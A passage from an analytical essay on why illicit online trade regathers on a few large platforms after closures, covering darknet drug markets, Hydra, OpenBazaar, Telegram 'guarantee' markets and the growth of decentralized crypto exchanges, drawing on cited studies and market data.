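Dream's operators closed it voluntarily in the spring of 2019. DarkOwl's *Darknet Whack-A-Mole* reports that some forum users immediately suspected police had been running it for months, as they had run Hansa. People still moved to the next large site, Wall Street Market, which most forums were recommending. Its administrators began an exit scam in late April, and police shut it down soon afterwards. By then it had 5,400 registered sellers and more than 1.15 million customer accounts, according to Riehle's *Dark Web Marketplaces Taken Down*.

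Broadhurst and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of darknet market seizures on opioid availability*, tracked opioid listings on 12 large markets throughout 2019, so they could compare several closures in one year. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *New research reveals the impact of darknet market seizures on opioid availability* describes three of them:

- After Dream closed voluntarily, sellers spread out over new and established markets, and the total number of opioid listings rose.
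- After police closed Wall Street Market, which had carried most of the fentanyl listings, its sellers moved elsewhere.
- After police closed Berlusconi, a market that had grown by absorbing users from the others, total opioid listings fell significantly.

The rise after Dream's closure does not necessarily mean that more opioids were for sale, because a seller who loses one shop and opens two others will list the same stock twice. But according to The Area News, 74% of the more than 4,100 opioid sellers in the study used only one market. Those sellers had no second shop when their market closed.

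The institute's deputy director, Rick Brown, concluded that police need to keep up the pressure, because total listings did not fall until several major markets had closed. This is plausible, since each closure leaves fewer places to go, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single sequence of closures with no comparison group. Berlusconi was also the last of the three to close, so the study had the least time to detect a recovery after its closure, and Broadhurst and colleagues found that most effects were short-lived.

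They also found that closures, especially by police, raised opioid prices and reduced the availability of fentanyl in particular. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni had found no rise in prices after Operation Onymous. Some sellers switched from fentanyl to other opioids or other illegal drugs. This was benign displacement if the replacements were less deadly than fentanyl, as most illegal drugs are.

Buyers of other drugs may hardly have noticed the closures. One customer in Bristol told Vice that finding two replacement markets, Empire and Nightmare, took ten minutes, and that the usual seller was already there. Nightmare soon had more than 60,000 drug listings, compared with 48,000 on Dream in the summer of 2017. Canberra Daily reported that Empire was the only one of the markets Broadhurst and colleagues had started with to survive the year.

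## Why illicit trade gathers again on a few large sites: OpenBazaar, Hydra Market and Telegram

Police raids and exit scams closed one darknet market after another between 2013 and 2019, but the trade usually gathered again on one or two large sites. Users kept choosing large markets despite the risks because they offer advantages that small markets and markets with no operator cannot easily match.

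### What a large market offers

Buyers want many sellers to choose from and sellers want many buyers, so each group attracts the other, which economists call a network effect. AlphaBay had 250,000 drug listings when it closed, and Reason's *Five Lessons from the Hansa and AlphaBay Busts* noted that at that scale a buyer could find anything at a reasonable price.

Suppose market A has 8,000 buyers and 400 sellers, and market B has 2,000 buyers and 100 sellers. Both have 20 buyers per seller, but buyers will prefer A because they are more likely to find what they want there. Say one seller in 100 stocks the product a buyer wants, and each of those sellers is out of stock a fifth of the time. On B, only one seller stocks it, so the buyer can't get it 20% of the time. On A, four sellers stock it, and if they run out independently, all four are out of stock only about once in 600 visits.

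Now suppose police close a third market with 1,000 buyers and 50 sellers. If 900 of the buyers go to A for its selection and 100 go to B, A has 8,900 buyers and B has 2,100. If each buyer places one order a month, the first displaced seller to join A can expect 22.2 orders a month, compared with 20.8 on B. Sellers will keep preferring A until the two markets again have the same number of buyers per seller, with 45 of the 50 displaced sellers on A and 5 on B. A then has an even better selection for the next group of displaced buyers.

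A's size also makes it a more attractive target. Suppose a seller earns $40 an order and has $1,000 in escrow, with a 5% monthly risk of losing it on A and a 2% risk on B. The extra risk on A costs the seller $30 a month, but the extra orders bring in about $56. The seller would choose B only if the monthly risks differed by more than 5.6 percentage points. The risk of prison could change this result, but only if the seller believes it is higher on the larger market.

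Another advantage of central markets is that the operator manages reviews and settles disputes. Buyers can rely on a seller's reviews only if somebody keeps them in one place and removes the fake ones. Buyers and sellers also need somebody to settle their disputes, because they can't go to court.

Finally, an operator has to pay for staff and for protection against attacks, and these costs do not rise in proportion to sales. If each market spends $20,000 a month on them, that is $10 per order on B but only $2.50 on A. The larger market can therefore charge a lower commission or buy better protection.

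### Where users went after 24 closures

*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) followed Bitcoin payments to see where users went. Bitcoin's public ledger records every payment but lists addresses instead of names, and one person can have many addresses. Chainalysis had grouped the addresses that seemed to share an owner and worked out which groups belonged to 31 darknet markets. About 8.4 million apparent users dealt with these markets between June 2011 and July 2019. In that time, 24 of the markets closed, about half of them in exit scams.

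The researchers counted someone as a migrant if they started trading on another market only after their own had closed. In the first week after a closure, an average of 66% of migrants went to the same market, and only 4% joined more than one. The most popular destination roughly doubled its share of all darknet trade, to 27%, within about six days. The second most popular destination's share rose from 5% to 8.7%.

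ElBahrawy and colleagues found that after 41% of closures, the top destination for the closed market's users was the market with the most trade. They call this typical, though it happened less than half the time even when they left out Russian-language markets, which few outsiders joined. It was still far more common than chance would predict, since with ten markets open, users choosing at random would make the largest one the top destination about 10% of the time. Familiarity also seems to have mattered. The top destination was always one of the three markets that had shared the most users with the closed one, perhaps because those users recommended it to others.

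Total trade recovered within nine days on average, with a median of three days. This is much faster than the recovery after AlphaBay, which took up to a month, or the nine-week slump in reviews after Operation Onymous. The difference is probably due to how ElBahrawy and colleagues measured recovery. They used a stock traders' momentum indicator, which compares a 12-week moving average with a 26-week one. It turns up when trade begins to pick up, though trade may still be well below its earlier level.

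Heavy users were the most likely to move. The median migrant had exchanged $3,883 with other users in the data, ten times as much as the median user who did not migrate. Many of the others had barely used the markets, since 38% of all users made only one transaction. A closure can therefore drive away many casual users but barely reduce trade. The data may exaggerate how many quit, because someone who returned with a new Bitcoin wallet would look like one user leaving and another arriving.

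### OpenBazaar: a market with no operator

Displaced traders could also have moved to a market that police could not seize. Programmers planned one in 2014 in response to Silk Road's closure. They first called it DarkMarket (unrelated to the site that police seized in 2021), then renamed it OpenBazaar and promoted it for trade of all kinds. Slashdot's *After Silk Road 2.0 Bust, Eyes Turn To 'Untouchable' Decentralized Market* reported the expectation that police might arrest individual users but the network would survive. The company OB1 led development, and the market launched in 2016.

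OpenBazaar was a program that buyers and sellers installed on their own computers. Each seller's computer held that seller's listings, and the computers of people who had viewed them kept temporary copies. A distributed hash table, a shared directory like the one BitTorrent uses, recorded where to find everything. Buyers could pay the seller directly or use multisignature escrow, in which a moderator, another user working for a small fee, settled any dispute.

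In *Open Market or Ghost Town?*, Arps and Christin measured how much people used OpenBazaar between June 2018 and September 2019. Every few hours, their software requested the addresses of other computers from each one it could find, then copied all the listings and reviews. In 14 months, they found 6,651 participants, more than half of whom appeared on one day at most. About 80 were online on a typical day. Only 167 of the 1,421 sellers had a recorded sale.

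Recorded sales came to about $86,000, roughly what Silk Road sold in seven hours in early 2013. OpenBazaar did not require reviews, so actual sales were higher. But even if only one buyer in ten left a review, the total for 14 months would equal less than three days of sales on Silk Road.

The $86,000 excludes one seller who had apparently made 60% of all sales. This seller's reviews were glowing, uninformative and posted close together, and three were for a kilogram of cocaine priced at more than $36,000. Arps and Christin concluded that almost all the reviews were fake. A central market would probably have banned the seller, but nobody on OpenBazaar could. Moderators, who arbitrated disputes, could not help either, because sellers decided whether to offer one, and this seller did not.

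The design was also inconvenient. A new seller had to keep a computer running almost all the time, because a shop that nobody had visited had no copies elsewhere and disappeared when its owner went offline. BeInCrypto's *Whatever Became of Decentralized Marketplace OpenBazaar* describes a vicious circle in which inconvenience kept buyers away and the lack of buyers drove out sellers. Arps and Christin add that newcomers had more to learn than on a central site. They also found that the default settings revealed users' internet addresses, which would have worried anyone selling drugs.

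Search remained centralized, as it had in file sharing. OpenBazaar came with a search engine that OB1 ran, and OB1 left drug listings out of the results. People could add other search engines, but only if they already knew about them.

OB1's policy makes OpenBazaar an imperfect test of whether drug dealers want a decentralized market. Most listings were for legal goods, which people could buy more easily on eBay. Yet those who did buy on OpenBazaar mostly wanted the drugs that OB1 was hiding, which made up more than three-quarters of recorded sales by value.

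A better test happened by chance during the study, when Dream Market and Wall Street Market closed within days of each other in spring 2019. Displaced traders could have moved to OpenBazaar, which had no operator, but the number of people online there stayed at about 80. A software update in March 2019 caused Arps and Christin to miss some people who connected through Tor, so they may have missed a few arrivals, but probably not a large migration.

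OB1 raised $9.25 million from investors, more than 100 times the sales the study recorded. By September 2020 it had spent nearly all of this, and the project relied on donations, according to CoinDesk's *OpenBazaar Co-Founder Explains Why Web 3’s Answer to eBay Folded Its Tents*. It closed in 2021. The network had no operator for police to arrest, but it depended on one company for its development and its main search engine.

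### Hydra Market: more than six years without a closure

Russia's online drug trade shows how large a central market can become when it stays open. Hydra Market opened in November 2015 and ran until German authorities seized it on 5 April 2022. By July 2019 it had received about $475 million in Bitcoin, according to ElBahrawy and colleagues, compared with $529 million for AlphaBay over its whole life. It then grew much faster, with turnover of more than $1 billion in 2020 alone, according to *Crypto, Cash-outs, and Closures* (2023), a report by Flashpoint, a company that monitors online crime.

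Buyers had reasons to trust Hydra's existing sellers because the site had a long record of reviews and made it hard for new sellers to join. Hydra was also a center for services that converted cryptocurrency into cash. These services attracted criminals who had no interest in drugs and made the site more useful to drug sellers, who had to convert their earnings.

Hydra's long life probably contributed to its size. ElBahrawy and colleagues studied the closures of 24 markets, which lasted a median of about 14 months and in every case less than three and a half years, so Hydra had much longer to accumulate users and reviews. A raid in September 2017 also closed Hydra's main competitor, the Russian Anonymous Marketplace, the only other Russian-language market in the study.

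This suggests that repeated closures may have limited the English-language trade even though they never ended it. Each closure sent users to another central market, but that market rarely had time to grow as large as Hydra. But this argument rests on Hydra alone, and Hydra was unusual in other ways. Its sellers used couriers, who hid the drugs at agreed places for buyers to collect, so foreign markets that shipped by post were poor substitutes. Language also separated its customers from those markets. Hydra might have dominated Russia even if police had closed it once or twice.

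Hydra's closure caused a sharp fall in trade. In the first month, the early successor OMG!OMG! took in about $12 million, while Hydra had averaged more than $80 million a month in 2020. A year later, five markets led the Russian-language trade. The table combines Flashpoint's count of listings with revenue estimates from the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, which Flashpoint also published.

| Market | Listings | Money received in March 2023 |
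|---|---|---|
| OMG!OMG! | 5,755 | No figure |
| Mega | 5,030 | Nearly $40 million |
| Solaris | 4,849 | No figure |
| Blacksprut | 4,313 | About $20 million |
| Kraken | 2,095 | $10 million |

Sellers had spread their listings fairly evenly over four of the markets, but buyers clearly preferred Mega. A seller can open shops on several markets at little extra cost, while a buyer needs only one good market. A trade therefore looks more fragmented when measured by listings than by money spent.

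Mega, Blacksprut and Kraken together received about $70 million that month. That rate would bring in $840 million a year, so they had apparently recovered most of Hydra's 2020 turnover. But the two figures may not measure quite the same thing, and Hydra could have grown further by 2022. Flashpoint, by contrast, reports that considerably less money passed through darknet markets, and says American sanctions kept any one successor from matching Hydra's size and reputation.

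The successors also knocked competitors offline, broke into their systems and published the names of their staff. In October 2022, investigators found that an address connected to Solaris had paid about $50,000 to a hacking group for an attack on RuTor, a forum that supported OMG!OMG!. Such spending makes sense if the operators expected most buyers to end up on one market, because the winner would gain far more than the attack cost.

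Hydra's reputation was valuable even after the site closed. Kraken used a similar logo and claimed that former Hydra administrators had built the new site, although Flashpoint found no evidence of this. Services that turned cryptocurrency into cash reopened under new names because they feared the police, then told customers that they had once traded on Hydra. Buyers could not check these claims because the old reviews had disappeared with the site.

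Some Russian sellers opened their own websites or automated shops on the messaging app Telegram, and others went back to selling offline. Flashpoint calls the Telegram shops decentralized but does not estimate how much they sold.

### Telegram and the guarantee markets

The largest illegal markets on Telegram grew up around online fraud. They call themselves "guarantee" markets because they hold payments in escrow. Their merchants offer stolen data, scam software and money-laundering services, and take payment in USDT, a digital token that the company Tether issues and keeps at about one dollar.

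Huione Guarantee, part of a Cambodian financial group, was the biggest. It had handled about $27 billion when it closed in May 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban*. That is many times more than any darknet drug market handled, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. When a customer sends a merchant $1 million to launder, the full amount counts toward the market's total, although the merchant earns only a fee.

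Huione closed after the blockchain analysis firm Elliptic published its findings and Telegram removed thousands of channels belonging to Huione and a competitor, Xinbi Guarantee. Huione told its merchants to move to Tudou Guarantee, another market on Telegram. Huione had bought 30% of Tudou five months earlier, according to The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026), so it had probably prepared for a ban.

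Tudou's daily receipts rose nearly 70-fold, and Xinbi's rose 90% after it quickly returned to Telegram, according to TRM Labs' *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services*.

Analysts disagree about how completely Huione Guarantee stopped. CryptoRank's *Tudou Guarantee emerges as key successor after Huione darknet shutdown* reported Elliptic's finding that payments to Huione had fallen to "negligible levels", but TRM Labs found that it still received a steady $30 million a day, half its 2024 peak. The firms may have assigned the same wallets to different markets. TRM Labs noticed that former Huione merchants were using the same wallets on Tudou and thought the two markets were probably merging. If so, part of Tudou's growth was existing Huione trade under a new name.

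Tudou did not lead for long. Cybersecurity Help's *Illegal Telegram marketplace Tudou Guarantee winds down operations* reported that it handled more than $12 billion before it stopped trading in its public groups in January 2026. By then, governments had put much more pressure on Huione than Telegram had. ICIJ's *Cambodian payment processor freezes customer funds before regulators shut it down* reported that Cambodia's central bank closed the group's payment business after a run on deposits. In April 2026, China obtained the extradition of Huione's chairman, Li Xiong.

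Xinbi then took the lead. According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defense and security think tank, it has handled $21 billion in total and now takes in $35 million a day. That daily amount is a little more than half of Huione's peak by TRM Labs' figures. After the 2025 ban, Xinbi kept its name and opened new channels. In about a year, the largest share of this trade had moved from Huione to Tudou and then to Xinbi, so each closure led the trade to gather again on another market.

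### Do many channels on one platform count as decentralization?

A market on Telegram can have thousands of channels and no website of its own. If police or moderators remove one channel, the others keep working, and a replacement is easy to create. The market still depends on several companies, even though its many channels make it look decentralized. Telegram can delete all of the market's channels. The market's operator holds payments in escrow and decides who may trade. Tether can freeze the tokens traders use for payment, as it did with a Huione-linked wallet in July 2024.

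Telegram's 2025 ban was enough to close Huione Guarantee, as one would expect of a centralized market. Xinbi survived the same ban because Telegram let it come back. Elliptic's chief scientist, Tom Robinson, told The Hacker News that Telegram had since stopped acting against such markets and that about as many were operating as before. These markets survive largely because Telegram tolerates them. If Telegram kept deleting their new channels, they would have to persuade their customers to follow them to another app.

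Telegram could change its policy at any time. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, noted that the company had historically ignored requests to moderate content or help the police, and asked how long its new cooperation would last. Huione had tried to protect itself by launching its own dollar token, which it said nobody could freeze, but people who used the token depended on Huione instead of Tether.

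Trade in stolen accounts and other tools for fraud may have dispersed more. *Fraud shops scatter to Telegram after big takedowns* (IntelFusions, 2026) cites a report by the security company Rapid7 that buyers have left large markets for specialist shops, Telegram channels and direct deals. Europol noticed a similar shift in 2025 among sellers of drugs and counterfeit goods, who were moving to single-seller shops, according to ThaiCERT's *Operation RapTor” Leads to Arrest of Over 270 Dark Web Traffickers*.

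The trade in stolen accounts may depend less on a central market than the drug trade does, because a seller can prove online that an account works, while a buyer can't test pills online. Xleet, one of the shops that Rapid7 monitors, often shows buyers this proof before they pay, which leaves fewer disputes for an arbiter to settle.

This is evidence of fragmentation, since each shop still has an owner. The shops may not all be small, either. Rapid7 cites estimates that one of them, BlackPass, has sold hundreds of millions of accounts. Sellers who have left the large markets also still need customers to find them, and some pay a central site for publicity. Styx, another of the shops, rents advertising space to sellers who do most of their business on their own Telegram channels.

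### Operation TorNado: arrests from the records of closed markets

Police can keep using a central market's records long after they close the site. On 12 November 2026, American and European authorities announced 354 arrests in Operation TorNado, which had run in 14 countries since May 2025. Investigators looked for people who had traded on five markets that were already offline: Archetyp, Bohemia, Nemesis, Kingdom and Tor2Door (Zorz, 2026, *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado*). They used information from the closed markets to link sellers' accounts to real people, according to *Operation TorNado Nets 354 Arrests and $234 Million* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), which cites the US Department of Justice.

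Reviews, order histories and dispute records help strangers trust each other, but they also help investigators build a case. Traders on a large market therefore risk prosecution even after it closes. The worked example above includes only the escrow that a seller might lose in a closure, so it understates the risk of using a large market.

Moving to forums, single-seller shops or encrypted messaging services did not always protect people, because police pursued users there too. One target was a group in Oregon accused of selling cocaine and other drugs through a Telegram channel, according to King (2026), in *Map shows global dark web crackdown as FBI announces arrests*.

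The risk to an ordinary user nevertheless appears small. Archetyp alone had more than 600,000 users, according to *Markt dicht, jacht open, 354 darkwebaanhoudingen* (Lahousse, 2026). Even if everyone arrested had used that market, police would have caught fewer than one in 1,600 of its users. Large sellers faced a much higher risk because investigators concentrated on them. Police also reached some people without arresting them. In Finland, they made one arrest but questioned suspects 159 times.

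Nobody has yet published an estimate of how the operation affected sales. Europol said that darknet markets "continue to adapt despite takedowns", according to Tuoi Tre News' *Global police crackdown on dark web nets 350 arrests* (2026). Europol's 2026 assessment of organized crime online found that new markets quickly replace closed ones and that the trade is splitting into platforms that each specialize in one kind of crime.

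## Crypto exchanges: did enforcement cause the growth of decentralized trading?

OpenBazaar had no operator and almost no customers. Decentralized exchanges, which let people trade crypto assets without handing them to a company, have been far more successful. They handled $279 billion of trades in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *DEXs Accounted for 19.8% of Combined CEX and DEX Spot Volume* (2026). They gained little ground when enforcement was heaviest, and most of their growth came after the United States eased enforcement. News reports have still often credited regulators with this growth, because governments have spent years suing or banning the companies that run centralized exchanges.

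Another difference from drug sales is that crypto trading is legal in most countries. Outside China, authorities mainly wanted exchanges to register, check their customers' identities and obey sanctions. A trader whose exchange got into trouble could usually move to another company.

### How the two kinds of exchange work

A centralized exchange combines the jobs of a stockbroker and a stock market. Customers send it their money and crypto assets, and it records what each of them owns. It keeps a list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices, called an order book, and matches those offers on its own computers. Customers have to trust the company that runs the exchange to return their assets, and the authorities can sue that company.

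A decentralized exchange is a set of smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that run automatically when someone sends them a transaction. Traders keep their assets in their own digital wallets until the trade, and the program completes either both halves of the swap or neither. Lee points out in *Decrypting Crypto* that a truly decentralized exchange has no intermediary to carry out the checks that American law requires of exchanges.

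Most decentralized exchanges use an automated market maker instead of an order book. People deposit two tokens in a shared pool and earn fees from each trade. The price comes from the constant-product formula, *x·y = k*, where *x* and *y* are the amounts of the two tokens in the pool and *k* must stay the same after a trade.

Suppose a pool holds 100 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and 200,000 dollar tokens, each worth $1. Then *k* is 20 million, and ether starts at $2,000. A trader pays in 10,000 dollar tokens, so the pool now holds 210,000. To keep *k* the same, it must hold 20,000,000 ÷ 210,000 = 95.24 ether, so the trader receives the other 4.76, paying $2,100 per ether. The price for the next small trade is 210,000 ÷ 95.24, or about $2,205. If ether is cheaper elsewhere, other traders can profit by buying it there and selling it to the pool, which brings the pool's price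 back down. A typical fee of 0.3% would cost the first trader about 0.01 ether.

The trader paid 5% more than the starting price because the order was large for the pool. The same order would have cost about $2,001 per ether in a pool 100 times bigger. Traders therefore prefer big pools, and depositors prefer pools where many people trade. This network effect resembles the one that favored large darknet markets, and it helps explain why a few decentralized exchanges handle most of the trading.

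### What traders did after each enforcement action

China ordered its exchanges to stop trading in September 2017. Uniswap, later the largest decentralized exchange, did not open until November 2018, so people who wanted to keep trading had few practical alternatives to centralized exchanges abroad. By the time China announced a broader ban in 2021, many of the Chinese exchanges had also moved important parts of their business out of the country, according to McGraw Hill (2021).

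In October 2020, American authorities charged BitMEX, a large exchange for crypto derivatives, and its founders with breaking registration and anti-money-laundering rules. Decentralized trading fell 23% that month, from $24 billion to $18.5 billion, its first fall since April (The Block, *Monthly decentralized exchange volumes declined in October, falling to $18.5 billion*, 2020). Trading on centralized exchanges fell 25.8% (The Block, *Legitimate volume on spot crypto exchanges fell to $125.8 billion in October*, 2020). Decentralized volume therefore barely changed as a share of centralized volume, moving from 14.2% in September to 14.7% in October. These figures cover spot trading, in which people exchange the assets themselves. Many BitMEX customers wanted to bet on prices with borrowed money, so Uniswap, a decentralized spot exchange, was a poor substitute.

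China began its second crackdown in May 2021 and banned all cryptocurrency transactions on 24 September. Two days later dYdX, a decentralized derivatives exchange, passed the American company Coinbase in daily trading volume. FXStreet (2021) linked dYdX's growth to the ban, and Forkast noted that most people who signed up were in mainland China.

But dYdX was also paying its customers to trade. Every 28 days, it gave out tokens based on the fees each trader had paid and the size of their open positions, and one of these periods was about to end. Delphi Digital's *PBOC Signals Support, dYdX Flips Coinbase* (2021) concluded that traders trying to collect more tokens had probably caused the spike. Daily volume had fallen 90% within a week of the previous period's end, according to CoinGape's *dYdX 24-Hours Transaction Volumes Surges Above Coinbase's, But Here's the Catch* (2021). The ban may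 have brought in some customers, but the rewards explain the timing better. dYdX stayed ahead of Coinbase for one day, as BloombergQuint's *DeFi Upstart dYdX Briefly Overtook Coinbase in Crypto Trading* reported.

The rise in June 2023 looked more like a result of enforcement. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, on 5 June and Coinbase the next day. Customers withdrew more than $1 billion, net of deposits, from each exchange within 24 hours, according to Weiss (2023, *Coinbase and Binance each see net outflows of more than $1 billion*). Finneseth (2023, *DEX trading volumes soar as traders flee Coinbase and Binance*) puts the Coinbase figure much lower, at $105 million, but agrees that Binance lost more than $1 billion over the week.

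Decentralized trading rose 158%, from $1.2 billion on 4 June to $3.09 billion on 5 June, though Finneseth incorrectly gives the increase as 257%. Daily trading on Uniswap's main version grew about fivefold, from $199 million on 4 June to $994 million on 7 June. Both comparisons start from a Sunday, when trading is often slow.

The surge was over by the end of June. Uniswap's trading volume for the month was $29.5 billion, about 10% less than in May, according to CoinGecko data that Binance republished. The Block's *Traders flocking back to centralized exchanges amid bitcoin rally* (2023) reports that traders were returning to centralized exchanges by the week ending 24 June because the investment company BlackRock had applied to launch a Bitcoin fund. Some of the money that left Binance and Coinbase had also gone directly to other centralized exchanges. Finneseth reports that OKX took in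 $315 million that week and Bybit $101 million.

In November 2023, Binance pleaded guilty to breaking anti-money-laundering and sanctions laws and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. This time the monthly figures did not rise, even briefly.

*DEX to CEX Volume Ratios Reach New Highs in 2025* (Lim, 2025) gives monthly spot volume on the ten largest decentralized exchanges as a percentage of volume on the ten largest centralized ones. The table shows this ratio around the main events since 2021.

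| Event | Month before | Month of event | Month after | Three months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's ban, 24 September 2021 | 10.4% | 9.9% | 7.4% | 12.9% |
| FTX collapse, November 2022 | 6.3% | 8.8% | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| US suits, 5–6 June 2023 | 11.8% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Binance's guilty plea, 21 November 2023 | 9.4% | 9.3% | 9.1% | 8.4% |

The ratio was lower in the month after each of the three enforcement actions. It rose to 14.6% in early 2022, and Chinese traders may have contributed to the rise as exchanges closed their accounts. By April it had fallen back to 8.7%.

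Traders may also have moved before the American lawsuits. CoinJournal's *Crypto volumes continue to lag, Bitcoin & Ether fees down* notes that Coinbase had received a formal warning from the SEC months earlier. The ratio rose from 7.2% in February 2023 to 10.3% in March, and Lim links this rise to the American crackdown. But Silicon Valley Bank, which held part of the reserves behind USDC, a major dollar token, also failed that March. USDC's price briefly fell well below a dollar, which set off a rush of trading, and monthly totals cannot separate the effect of that rush from the effect of the crackdown.

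Worldwide totals can also hide displacement in a small part of the market. After most large exchanges stopped trading the privacy-focused currency Monero, probably because of regulation, its users moved toward decentralized platforms, according to *Moneros Decentralized P2P Exchanges* (2025). This is consistent with the rest of the evidence, because Monero's users had lost most of their centralized exchanges, whereas Binance's customers could move to OKX.

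### FTX: a loss of trust without a crackdown

FTX was one of the three largest centralized exchanges until November 2022, when it emerged that its founders had taken about $9 billion of customers' money for risky investments. The case is a useful comparison because regulators had not shut FTX down, so customers had a strong reason to distrust centralized exchanges but no new reason to fear the authorities.

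Many people in the industry expected traders to move to decentralized exchanges, and the prices of tokens connected with those exchanges rose. Ding, Ding and Lin (2025) tested whether traders did move in *From CeFi to DeFi*. They identified 1,114 Ethereum addresses belonging to centralized exchanges and 32 million addresses that had dealt with them. Exchanges give each customer a personal deposit address, so the researchers treated wallets that paid into the same deposit address as one person's. This reduced the addresses to about 8 million users, from whom they drew a sample.

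The paper then compared people who kept more than half of their crypto assets on centralized exchanges with otherwise similar people who kept less there. It excluded anyone with at least half of their assets on FTX, because losing money might itself have changed their behavior.

People who relied on centralized exchanges cut their transactions there by 22.6% in the month of the collapse, relative to the comparison group, but returned to normal within about three months. Their use of decentralized finance, which includes lending as well as exchanges, fell by about 20% and did not recover. Of those who had never used decentralized finance, only 8% tried it after the collapse, while 44% became inactive or left the market.

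Many of those who stayed moved toward bigger exchanges. Users of small centralized exchanges became 4.9 percentage points less likely to trade on a small exchange in a given month and 0.7 points more likely to trade on a large one. Transactions also rose on exchanges that published proof of their reserves and fell on those that did not. Ding and colleagues regard both size and proof of reserves as unreliable signals, since FTX had been large and proof of reserves shows a company's assets but not its debts.

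The market totals are slightly more favorable to decentralized exchanges. *On The Quality Of Cryptocurrency Markets* (2021), since updated to cover FTX, found that trading on the centralized exchanges Binance and Kraken fell for two months after FTX's bankruptcy. Lim's ratio rose from 6.3% to 8.8% in November 2022, more than in the month of any enforcement action in the table, but about two-thirds of that increase had disappeared by February 2023. But when hackers stole more than $1.4 billion from Bybit in February 2025, the ratio fell that month and the next.

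Ding and colleagues think few people moved to decentralized exchanges because few understood them. In August 2025 they surveyed 823 Americans who had traded crypto assets, asking them to imagine that they were Binance customers and choose where to trade next. Before choosing, respondents learned why FTX had failed, how decentralized exchanges work, both, or neither. Learning how decentralized exchanges work raised the share who chose one by 31.7 percentage points, while learning why FTX had failed had no significant effect on their choices.

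This is the basis for the paper's headline result that 30 percent more users would move once informed. It should not be read as a forecast, because the choice was hypothetical and respondents gave up nothing by making it. They had also just read a description that gave several advantages of decentralized exchanges and one disadvantage.

The same paper's blockchain data suggest a much smaller effect. Customers of centralized exchanges who had already used decentralized finance knew much of what the survey taught. After FTX collapsed, they increased their decentralized transactions by only 0.05 a month compared with customers who had never used it. The share of assets they kept in their own wallets rose by 1.3 percentage points. They also increased their transactions on centralized exchanges by 0.42 a month, so knowing about decentralized finance did not lead them to leave those exchanges.

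### Why decentralized trading grew

Analysts measure the importance of decentralized exchanges by comparing their trading volume with either that of centralized exchanges or the combined total. In September 2026, decentralized exchanges handled $279 billion in trades and centralized exchanges handled $1.13 trillion, so decentralized volume was 24.7% of centralized volume and 19.8% of the combined total. News reports often call both percentages a "share". The table gives both for spot trading from 2020 onward.

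| Period | Decentralized volume as % of centralized | As % of combined total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 0.8% | 0.8% | The Block |
| August 2020 | 6% | 5.7% | The Block |
| 2021 | 9.4% | 8.6% | Lim |
| 2022 | 9.4% | 8.6% | Lim |
| 2023 | 9.6% | 8.8% | Lim |
| 2024 | 10.9% | 9.8% | Lim |
| January–November 2025 | 20.4% | 16.9% | Lim |
| July 2026 | 24% | 19.4% | The Block |
| September 2026 | 24.7% | 19.8% | EconoTimes |

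The figures for 2021 to 2025 are simple averages of Lim's monthly ratios. The 2020 figures come from The Block's *DEX volumes constituted 6% of centralized exchange volumes in August* (2020), and the July 2026 figure comes from The Block's *DEXs capture record 24% of spot crypto trading as CEX volumes sink* (2026).

Different data providers count different exchanges, so small differences between rows mean little. The Block called July's 24% a record, although its own *Centralized exchange spot volume hits 9-month low while DEX usage grows* (2025) had reported 29% for June 2025. *Crypto Wash Trading* (2021) found that unregulated centralized exchanges used fake trades to inflate their volumes on a large scale, in order to climb the rankings and attract customers. This would make decentralized exchanges look less important than they are. Rewards like those at dYdX can inflate decentralized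 volume too.

The broad pattern is clear despite these problems. The ratio rose steeply in 2020, mostly before the BitMEX charges. It then averaged around 10% for four years that included China's ban, the American lawsuits and Binance's guilty plea. It nearly doubled in 2025, the year the SEC dropped its cases against Coinbase and Binance. If enforcement had been the main reason traders moved to decentralized exchanges, the growth of those exchanges should have slowed when enforcement eased.

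The softer American policy could also have helped decentralized exchanges directly. The SEC had threatened to sue Uniswap's developer in 2024, but ended its investigation in February 2025. Enforcement may therefore have been holding back both centralized and decentralized exchanges. Ding and colleagues date the end of the long stagnation to 2025, when President Trump's promotion of cryptocurrency gained traction. Three days before taking office, Trump launched a memecoin, a token that people trade mostly for amusement or speculation.

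New tokens are the best-documented cause. Anyone can create a pool for a new token on Uniswap, while a centralized exchange has to decide to list it. CoinGecko's *CEX & DEX Trading Activity Report 2026* (2026) counted 24 million new tokens between January 2025 and January 2026. Uniswap offered 57% of them, while even the centralized exchanges that listed the most offered only about 0.01%. Someone who wants to speculate on a token within hours of its creation usually has to use a decentralized exchange. The ratio jumped from 10.3% in December 2024 to 18.7% in January 2025, which Lim attributes to a craze for memecoins on the Solana blockchain.

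Token rewards also played a part from the start. In June 2020, when the ratio more than doubled, Compound and Balancer had just launched tokens that let holders vote on how the projects were run, as The Block's *Bitcoin spot market volume fell by over 30% in June* noted. Both rewarded users with these tokens. Rewards later played a similar part in the trading of perpetual futures, contracts that let people bet on a price with no expiry date. Decentralized exchanges' share of this trading rose from 2.0% in January 2024 to 10.2% in January 2026, and CoinGecko credits the exchange Hyperliquid's token giveaway in November 2024 with starting the revival. Lim cautions that some of this trading may disappear when such programs end.

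Lower fees explain less of the growth, since neither type of exchange is always cheaper. Ding and colleagues put typical fees at 0.1–0.2% of a trade on centralized exchanges and 0.05–0.3% on Uniswap. Traders on a blockchain also pay the network for each transaction, but newer networks charge much less. The Block reports that services that search many pools for the best price can now draw on more funds. It also reports that faster swaps between blockchains have closed most of the gap that once made centralized exchanges the usual choice for anything more complicated than a spot trade. Lower network fees and better software can attract users without any legal pressure.

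The monthly ratio peaked at 37.4% in June 2025, in large part because of Binance, a centralized exchange. Its Binance Alpha platform sent customers' orders to pools on PancakeSwap, a decentralized exchange, so the figures count those trades as decentralized.

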